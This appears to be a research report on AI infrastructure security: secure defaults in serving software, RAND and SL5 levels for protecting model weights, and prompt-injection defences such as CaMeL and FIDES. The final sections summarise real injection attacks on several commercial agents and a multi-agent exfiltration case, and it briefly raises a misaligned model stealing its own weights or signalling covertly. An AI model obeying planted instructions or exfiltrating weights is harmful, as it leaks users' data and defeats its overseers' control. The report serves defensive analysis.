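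Ray's makers also had more reason to act than a volunteer would, because Anyscale sells a hosted version of Ray. That version already had a login when attackers were breaking into the free one. The free version was not secure by default, and its users went without basic protection for years. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require Anyscale to ship a secure default configuration in the EU from December 2027 if Ray counts as commercial because Anyscale sells hosting for it.

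Sarathi-Serve is a harder case, because Microsoft's researchers built it for research. Requiring years of maintenance for every such project would lead researchers to publish less code. They should at least say prominently that the software has a known flaw and isn't fit for production, and anyone who uses it in production anyway should be responsible for securing it.

Companies that package free software can also supply the secure defaults it lacks. Red Hat does this for Ray in its commercial AI platform, where it isolates clusters and requires a login by default. This helps Red Hat's customers but not people who download Ray directly. Companies would help more people by sending their improvements back to the original project. SGLang lists xAI, NVIDIA, Google Cloud and AWS among its adopters, and any of them could afford to finish SGLang's incomplete fixes.

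### Whether secure defaults slow models down

Oligo blames the copied code partly on a culture in which "performance is king". The few available measurements suggest that safety doesn't make models much slower, so that culture may be easier to change. In Hugging Face's test, safetensors loaded GPT-2, a small early language model, onto a GPU about twice as fast as pickle did, because the computer can copy the numbers almost directly into place instead of working through instructions. The test shows that the safer format can be faster, but it isn't strong evidence, because Hugging Face created the format and tested only one small model.

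NVIDIA and Modular don't appear to have published speed tests of their ShadowMQ fixes, so the following estimate is rough. If the processes exchange 10 kilobytes of instructions per step and a processor can compute NVIDIA's kind of check at 1 gigabyte per second, the check takes the sender and the receiver 10 microseconds each. If the model needs 20 milliseconds to produce a token, the check adds about 0.1% to that time. Keeping customers apart when they share an accelerator may reduce throughput more, because it can leave part of the chip idle.

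The main drawback of Ray's new default is the time administrators need to set it up. According to Ray's development documentation, every machine and client needs the same token, and monitoring tools lose access to a cluster's statistics until someone gives them the token or exempts the statistics from the check. A large company might spend several days on this. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100, a GPU the attackers looked for, at $3 to $4 an hour, so a month of unauthorised mining on eight of them would use $17,000 to $23,000 of computing time.

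## Protecting model weights in AI data centres

The criminals who broke into Ray clusters could steal computing time, but the owners could shut them out and rebuild the machines. An intruder who copies a company's model weights does lasting harm because the company can't get the copy back. Since 2024, researchers and US government bodies have proposed protections for weights, including buildings meant to keep out the best-resourced intelligence agencies. No AI company appears to have reached that level of protection. Simple arithmetic also suggests that models serving the public can't be protected as well as models a company uses only internally.

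### Why stolen weights can't be recalled

A company cannot disable a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND estimated that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief might be able to infer the architecture, which is the structure the model had before training, from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and escapes the owner's monitoring and usage limits.

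RAND cites leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both apparently came from outsiders the companies had given copies to, so a more secure data centre would not have prevented them.

The size of model weights helps defenders. An engineer could memorise an algorithm or describe it over the phone, but a frontier model can take up terabytes, so a thief has to move a very large file out of the building, either over a network or on a physical drive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason.

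### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password cracking to a military takeover of the building, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
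|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
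| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Air gaps and specialised chips, under a 2026 draft standard |

RAND's security levels describe the attacker more specifically than those in IEC 62443, the industrial standard. Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacking state. A leading state can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year, but it rarely commits its best people and tools to one target.

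The top two levels rest on weaker evidence than the others. RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but disagreed more about states, whose operations mostly stay secret. RAND also rated the chance that a single operation succeeds, but a valuable model may attract many. If a system stops 95% of operations and faces 20 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, assuming they are independent.

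RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a standard that companies could certify against. IAPS later recommended that governments develop one in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against attacks by states.

### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In response, NIST held a workshop in July 2026 and published a first draft of SP 800-239 a few days later. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), adapts NIST's earlier work on supercomputers. It analyses threats and suggests remedies, but doesn't set requirements that an auditor could check.

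They divide the data centre into four zones.

| Zone | What it does | A main threat | A suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Receives requests and moves data in and out | Customers who copy a model by questioning it | Log questions and answers, and look for suspicious patterns |
| Computing | Trains and runs models on accelerators | Data leaking between customers who share a chip | Isolate each customer's work in hardware |
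| Data storage | Holds training data and model files | Theft or poisoning | Track who uses each version |
| Management | Lets administrators configure and monitor everything | Takeover of the controllers built into servers | Verify firmware before it runs |

The threat in the management zone is easy to overlook. Servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. It works independently of the operating system, so an intruder who controls it can bypass ordinary security software and may remain even after the operating system is reinstalled.

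In the access zone, a thief may be able to imitate a model without breaking in. In a distillation attack, the thief sends the model a large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. This does not copy the weights, but the imitation may be good enough for the thief's purpose.

Guo and Tomlinson also cover failures not caused by an attacker. Accelerators sometimes produce wrong results without an error message, and in a very large data centre some hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour. They recommend redundant hardware and frequent checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in training. When a machine fails, the others can repeat only the lost work instead of restarting the whole run.

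The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology that controls power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST plans to cover separately. Guo and Tomlinson describe insider and supply-chain threats but offer few remedies specific to them. An operator could follow all their advice and still have a model stolen by a bribed technician using a portable drive.

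The draft also doesn't distinguish between levels of attacker. Guo and Tomlinson mention industrial spies and state-sponsored groups together, so an operator can't tell which measures would be enough against each. Adding RAND's levels would make the guidance more useful.

### What existing data-centre standards miss

Data centres already follow many security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines how well the most common ones fit a data centre where a single company trains frontier models. These standards include NIST's general frameworks, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audits that cloud customers often ask for, and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. The think tank concludes that they work well in the settings they were designed for, but that none was designed for AI training. It identifies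 six main gaps.

| Area | What the existing standards don't adequately cover |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | Most data moves between accelerators inside the building, where the usual inspection points don't exist |
| Management systems | One compromised management tool can affect a whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | Few companies make the key parts, so buyers have little bargaining power |
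| Checkpoints | A file that operators save for recovery is also a portable copy of the model |
| Detection and response | There is too much traffic to monitor in the usual ways, and stopping to investigate wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security | Signals that leak from equipment matter outside classified sites too |

The gap on checkpoints creates a conflict between resilience and security. An ordinary auditor would welcome frequent backups stored in several places. But a company that saves a checkpoint every hour for 60 days and keeps them all has 1,440 copies, and those from the last few days are probably worth nearly as much as the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems.

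It suggests that companies could take the strictest baseline in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and write an overlay adapting it to AI training, rather than start from scratch. For now, companies either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or devise their own controls, which makes them hard for outsiders to compare.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most demanding overlay so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was published as version 0.1 in March. It covers only the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, so that companies could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. A web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) was updated in June, but it is still version 0.1 and has the same number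 of controls, 43, so it probably didn't change much.

The threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and the use of a state's infrastructure. The defender is an AI company that has nearly automated its research. At that point, Thiergart and colleagues expect an AI model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the company rather than from paying customers.

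One proposal is to put a company's work on an air-gapped network, which may connect several sites, including offices. Each line between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves sit inside this network and contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. They run only code that has been tested and digitally signed. A researcher with a new training method can experiment on less sensitive models in the wider network, but has to get the code approved before it can run on the protected model. If the code crashes there, she has to fix it outside the enclave and get it approved again, because she can't log in and edit it.

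The buildings follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling completely enclose the space, and wireless devices are forbidden. Accelerators give off faint electromagnetic signals as they compute, and a well-equipped spy might extract secrets from these signals. The racks in the enclaves therefore need shielding that weakens the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced model could also try to communicate covertly by varying the signals.

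Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people.

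To secure their supply chains, companies must keep an inventory of suppliers, inspect critical hardware for tampering, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Testing a sample can reveal a defect that every chip shares, but the sample is unlikely to include a single altered chip. If a spy has tampered with one of 10,000 accelerators and the company tests 100, it has a 1% chance of testing the altered one.

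Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as a supply-chain risk too, because it might contain text or images designed to corrupt a model. New data stays in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review at least some of the flagged items. Thiergart and colleagues admit the best available detectors aren't good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

The draft has other significant gaps. It recognises that a misaligned model might try to steal its own weights, but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. Even industrial products certified by outside testers have had basic flaws, so self-certification would be weak evidence of protection against a foreign intelligence agency. Thiergart and colleagues list self-certification as an open question.

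### Confidential computing and attestation

A company can encrypt its weights on disk and in transit, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the server can then normally read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this because the hardware keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that the operating system and the data centre's staff can't read.

The company also has to verify that it is sending the weights to a genuine protected chip, which it does through attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware and signs the hash with the secret key. A separate server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both are correct, and in a form that only that chip can read. If an intruder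 installs modified firmware, the hash won't match and the server won't release the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to use these techniques to protect both a model and its users' data while the model answers requests. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for levels 4 and 5 where it is available. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of more than 20 experts and officials ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as the eighth. Several people behind the ranking work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, though RAND had the study independently reviewed.

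Current chips offer only part of what level 5 needs. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to block access to its memory in a way that even an intruder with full control of the server can't override. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. That may be reasonable for most customers, but a state agency might get someone into the building to probe the chip.

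Approved code can leak data too. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of numbers, another converts it to text and a third sends text to the user. Each is harmless alone, but an intruder who controls their order could use them to send out the weights a piece at a time. The chip's firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, companies could merge the operations into a single program that engineers have verified as a whole. They could do this without help from chip makers, but it would make their software more complicated.

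Attestation can't help if someone altered the chip in the factory, because the altered chip could report false information about itself. Improving the hardware takes years, since designers have to include security features before manufacture. An AI company that wants more secure chips in 2029 has to persuade suppliers now, and few suppliers need its business badly enough to redesign a product for it.

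### How long the weights would take to leave

Every protection so far could fail without anyone noticing. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add a hardware cap on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The shortest time in which a thief could send out a model is

T = S / B,

where S is the size of the model in bits and B is the cap in bits per second.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, has 8 × 10¹² bits of weights. Copying the weights out over a link capped at 1 megabit per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If each token of output takes 32 bits, the same link can carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 AI research agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A company could therefore get a lot of internal work done under this cap.

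A popular public service needs much more bandwidth. If it sends customers 10 million tokens a second, it needs 320 megabits per second, and an attacker could copy the weights out over the same link in about 7 hours.

| Output in tokens per second | Link needed | Shortest time to send out the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 31,000 | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 1 million | 32 Mbit/s | 2.9 days |
| 10 million | 320 Mbit/s | 7 hours |

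The company can improve these figures somewhat. Models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing this text before it leaves the enclave. If it makes up nine-tenths of the output, a service that generates 10 million tokens a second needs only the 32-megabit link. But the thief can also, for example, compress each parameter to 4 bits, which halves the time the theft takes and usually makes the model only a little worse.

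The 7-hour estimate also depends on the thief using the whole link, which would interrupt the service and probably raise an alarm. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic would need 29 days. Unlike the cap, however, this protection works only if somebody notices unusual traffic.

Even 93 days may not be long enough. RAND says that most of the advanced groups behind such intrusions go undetected for years, and a 1-megabit-per-second link could carry nearly four copies of the model in a year. To make the theft take two years, the company would have to lower the cap to about 127 kilobits per second, or 4,000 tokens a second. The time needed depends partly on how soon the model becomes obsolete. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to choose its own number.

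A company with several enclaves also has to add up their caps. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has a 1-megabit-per-second link, a thief could take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in about nine days. The cap also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out. The one-terabyte model in this example fits on a fingernail-sized memory card, so the cap is only useful together with the searches, guards and two-person rules.

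The SL5 draft is for internal use because of these numbers, and its network has no public components. A company could keep its best model there and sell access to a weaker one, but if it put the same weights on a public service, a thief would attack the public copy instead. Level 5 therefore makes the most sense for models that a company hasn't released yet or never will. It can't prevent distillation, since anyone who receives a model's answers can train on them, although limiting the answers leaves an imitator less training data.

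A compromise may be possible for a small number of outside users. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. They would control traffic with data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. RAND believes companies or governments could build the facilities now with proven technology. But their connectivity would be limited and their software hard to change, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response.

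### What AI companies say they have reached

The Institute for Security and Technology's page for *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at AI companies falls short of level 5, and that on the current path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach that level.

AI companies publish little about which attackers they can stop. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls with its Claude Opus 4 model, including early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It aimed these controls mainly at stopping attackers without state backing, which roughly corresponds to RAND's level 3. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models sets a similar minimum for companies that sign it.

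Other commitments were weaker. Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* points out that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It says OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo led the RAND study, so he was measuring the companies against his own levels. The companies may have changed their plans since.

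*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover risk management in general, and a company may do more than it promises. But phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are common in the policies, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has followed its own policy.

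Companies may also leave breaches unreported. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found that neither the AI companies nor their data centres were secure enough to stop a state from stealing model weights.

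A break-in can also help a thief without reaching the systems that hold the weights. Salary data and private messages can show which employees have access to the weights and which of them are unhappy or short of money, so a company needs to protect this information even if it guards its weights well.

### Cost, research speed and vetting

Nevo estimates that full-scale Level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. By comparison, IAPS says that data-centre operators already plan to invest hundreds of billions a year. Nevo wants the US government to own the facilities and run them with companies. He would begin with small pilot sites that run models without training them, so that engineers could solve the design problems first.

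Persuading anyone to pay may be harder than finding the money. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals its model, and a competitor that spends less on security can spend more on research. This is a good argument for public funding or for rules that apply to every leading company. But RAND warns in a separate study of government options that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. The SL5 draft partly avoids this problem because it applies only to models above a capability threshold, though each company sets its own threshold.

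Many researchers would also dislike having no internet connection on the secure network and having to wait for approval before running new code on the best models. Nevo replies that companies can prepare level 5 security without switching it on. Preparing would not in itself slow research, and they could activate the protections when a model became important enough. The task force aims to make this possible within six months of a decision.

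This reply is only partly convincing. A company has to pay for most of the project in advance, because the buildings and chips have to exist before anyone can switch them on. Six months is also a long time in AI, and a company would face the decision just when it had built a model that its competitors wanted to match. The competitive pressure that Nevo blames for weak security today would then be even stronger.

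The SL5 draft poses a problem for training one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres for this purpose, partly because a single site can't supply enough power. Under the draft, weight enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection, and large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange between sites a day, but they call this speculative and accept that such training may prove infeasible. They say they would change the requirement if someone showed that the long-distance links could be made secure.

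Vetting raises legal problems as well as practical ones. Private companies can't search the records that governments use for security clearances, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely they can monitor employees. The draft also doesn't settle how to screen people who aren't US citizens. Thiergart and colleagues concede that companies may need the government's help to vet staff well enough for level 5. Nevo thinks this may require changes to employment law and cites the US rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

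The two-person rule makes imperfect vetting less dangerous. If one in 200 of the people with the highest access secretly works for a foreign agency, the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair do is about 1 in 40,000. An agency with two recruits would try to get them onto the same shift, so the pairs should change often and unpredictably.

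## AI agents and the problem of prompt injection

An attacker can misuse a model without stealing its weights. In prompt injection, anyone who can put text in an email, document or web page that an agent reads can try to give it instructions, and the agent may carry them out with its user's permissions. Nobody has found a way to remove this weakness from language models. Researchers have instead designed agents whose actions stay within limits even when an attacker fools the model. These designs stop nearly all the attacks in published tests, but the agents complete fewer tasks and can still pass on false information.

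### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname and pastes the visitor's text between two quotation marks in a database command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. With a parameterised query, the database treats the text only as a value, so it searches for a customer whose surname is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

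A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in separation between instructions and data, and uses all of them to predict the next token. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this makes prompt injection fundamentally different from SQL injection. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the marks are also tokens, and the model may ignore them. He thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

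He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He says designers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and should limit those tools with ordinary software. He likes the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

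Defences that rely on training or filters have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a large public competition from March 2026 in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, treats the model as a component that an attacker may control. It develops a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into one model that plans and another that reads.

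Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send the budget to the address that Priya gave in Tuesday's meeting notes. Several people can edit the notes, including an outside contractor. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model sees Ana's request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, gets Priya's address from them, opens the budget and sends it to that address.
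2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and passes them to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
3. The interpreter stores the answer with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. The budget has a label too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Ana's company might allow the assistant to email a document only to people who may already read it.

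An attacker who fools the reading model can therefore change the value of a variable but can't give orders to the planner, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, explains. The labels and the policy are there to deal with false values. The results depend on what the attacker writes:

| Change to the notes | Result |
|---|---|
| An order to email the company's contracts to the attacker | Nothing happens, because the plan has no such step |
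| The attacker's address in place of Priya's | The policy blocks the email, because the attacker may not read the budget |
| The address of Ana's colleague Ben in place of Priya's | The budget goes to Ben if he may read it |
| A false account of what the meeting decided | The assistant repeats it if Ana asks for a summary |

The policy in this example can block legitimate recipients. People often send a document to someone because that person doesn't have access yet. If Priya isn't on the list of readers, the policy blocks her correct address too, and the assistant has to ask Ana, who then has to notice if an attacker has changed one letter of the address.

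### FIDES and its two labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. It gives every piece of data one label for secrecy and one for integrity.

The secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the budget, and Ana, Ben and Dev may read the notes, the label for a summary of both is

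{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Dev} = {Ana, Ben}.

The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query a separate model, which has no tools, about the contents. Unlike CaMeL's planner, this planner chooses each step as it goes and can read the variable's contents if necessary. After that, FIDES treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and blocks actions that require a trusted decision, such as making a payment.

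Costa and colleagues suggest a policy for messages that requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but not the text. This works well when Ana asks the agent to send her manager a summary of the notes, because she names the recipient herself. But it blocks her request about the budget, because the address comes from the notes.

FIDES offers a way around this. The planner can make the reading model choose from a fixed list, such as the addresses of the eight people Ana invited to the meeting. A choice among eight carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy could reasonably accept it. An attacker could still get the model to choose the wrong person on the list, but couldn't add a new address.

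### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) systems. It tests security by hiding attackers' instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The first four rows show the percentage of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
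|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

FIDES without the policy checks allowed 21 attacks, so hiding untrusted text isn't enough if the planner can open it and then act without restriction. The zeros in the table depend on a judgment. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and decided that none was a real breach, because they excluded attacks that only changed some text without altering the agent's steps or leaking secrets. That is fair as a test of their policies, but a user who received the altered text might still consider it a breach.

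Securing the agent reduced the share of tasks it completed by about 34 percentage points. Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused the names of variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other losses would remain even with a perfect model, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss for designs such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%, which is lower than the GPT-4o figures.

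These designs also use more computing power. In Ana's case, the reading model has to process the notes separately, which adds at least one model call and some delay. Costa and colleagues hadn't tried to make FIDES efficient, and they expect that handling several questions in one call would reduce this overhead.

### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads can't add a step to the plan, but the text may still determine which planned steps the agent takes. If Ana tells the agent to accept an invitation when the notes mention the budget and decline it otherwise, anyone who edits the notes can decide her reply. CaMeL also guarantees that each tool call complies with the policy if the labels are right and the interpreter works correctly.

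FIDES guarantees that secret data doesn't flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, but it doesn't prevent people from drawing conclusions from what the agent does. For example, if the agent visits a recruitment firm's website only when a confidential file lists vacancies, the firm can infer from the visit that there are vacancies, even though the agent sent it nothing from the file. FIDES also doesn't cover leaks through the timing or size of network messages.

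Neither system guarantees that the agent's output is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the reading model to produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person without violating any policy. An attacker could do more harm with a plausible lie. If the notes falsely say that a supplier has changed its bank account, the assistant may repeat this to Ana, who may then make the payment herself. A policy could require the text of every message to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of outside email.

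The guarantees also depend on assumptions that may fail in an ordinary office. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though someone may have shared it more widely. They assume that the tools work as described and that the user's request is honest. The software that enforces the rules can also have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

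### Agents that give orders to other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger vulnerability when one agent delegates work to others. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. In the applicant database, they had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, because it stayed inside a variable. But the agent's program pasted the variable's contents into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That second agent treated the message as its user's request, wrote a plan that included the email, and sent the data out.

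This is the same mistake as in SQL injection, and the same remedy works here. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each message between agents separate fields for instructions and data, and changed the interpreter so that nothing from a tool could enter the instruction field. The receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. This is possible because the messages between the models pass through ordinary software, which can keep the two fields apart.

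Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attack cases each, using a version of AgentDojo with several agents. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. The rate was 36.1% against GPT-4.1, the highest of the five, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and zero against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL on each agent, the average fell to 0.2%, and with the separate fields it fell to zero. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result doesn't make it immune, since other attackers may do better than the ones in the benchmark. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so they tested only the fixed plan, and an attacker who swapped one address for another could still have succeeded.

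On a second benchmark, with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and the separate fields lowered their completion rate by less than a further point. Most of the failures came from having to write the plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates, but the coordinating agent's plan continued unchanged.

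### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the secure designs. In practice, companies often make an ordinary agent ask a person before it does anything important. Earlier studies gave the secure agents no human help but compared them with ordinary agents that acted as if a person had approved every action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how many approvals each agent needs for the tasks it completes.

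The Prudentia agent adds two things to FIDES. It tells the planner the policies so that the planner can avoid breaking them, and it lets the planner ask the user to vouch for a document. Suppose an email lists ten jobs for the agent. Under FIDES, the user would have to approve each job, but with Prudentia they can approve the email once. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help. However, a single approval covers more, so a careless one does more harm. A user who only skims the email could authorise all ten jobs without noticing that one of them forwards the payroll to a stranger.

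Approvals are a weak safeguard if people grant them automatically. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent, and pay less attention as requests accumulate.

Programming agents are hard to control because they work through a shell, where one short command can start other programs and change many files. Software can't reliably predict what a command will do, so Flowsh, a Microsoft design, runs the command in a sandbox and observes it. Flowsh records which files the command reads and attaches their labels to whatever the command produces. The labels stay with the files, so an agent can't remove a secret's label by saving the secret and reopening it the next day. Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy allows. It can't take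 back a network message, so it checks each one before sending it.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task but completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. None of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded. Nineteen attacks is a small sample, but the test was severe because the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote after the injection.

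### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

In May 2026, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues returned to their case for fixed checks outside the model in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). To support it, they analysed eleven attacks on commercial and experimental agents and identified which of five principles each one broke. Least privilege and complete mediation come from Saltzer and Schroeder. The others are that attackers can't tamper with the parts that enforce the rules, that secrets don't flow to the wrong places, and that the design allows for human mistakes. Six of the attacks show the range:

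| Agent | What the attack did | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A web page planted an order in its long-term memory, and the Mac app then sent every later conversation to the attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Claude Code | A hidden prompt made it send secret keys out with `ping`, a network command that needed no approval | Least privilege, information flow |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made it search for private data and hide the data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
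| DeepSeek | A text file made it produce a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin | A website made it put its whole file system on the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude's computer-use agent | A web page persuaded it to paste a command into a terminal and run it | Least privilege, information flow, human mistakes |

All eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* broke the rule about information flow, which supports the use of labels. But the attacks aren't a random sample, since ten come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher and one of the paper's co-authors. The paper's table and text also differ on which principles two of the attacks broke. Naming the broken principle after an attack is easier than building an agent that follows it. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that their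 suggested defences for Copilot are incomplete, partly because nobody can list every safe web address.

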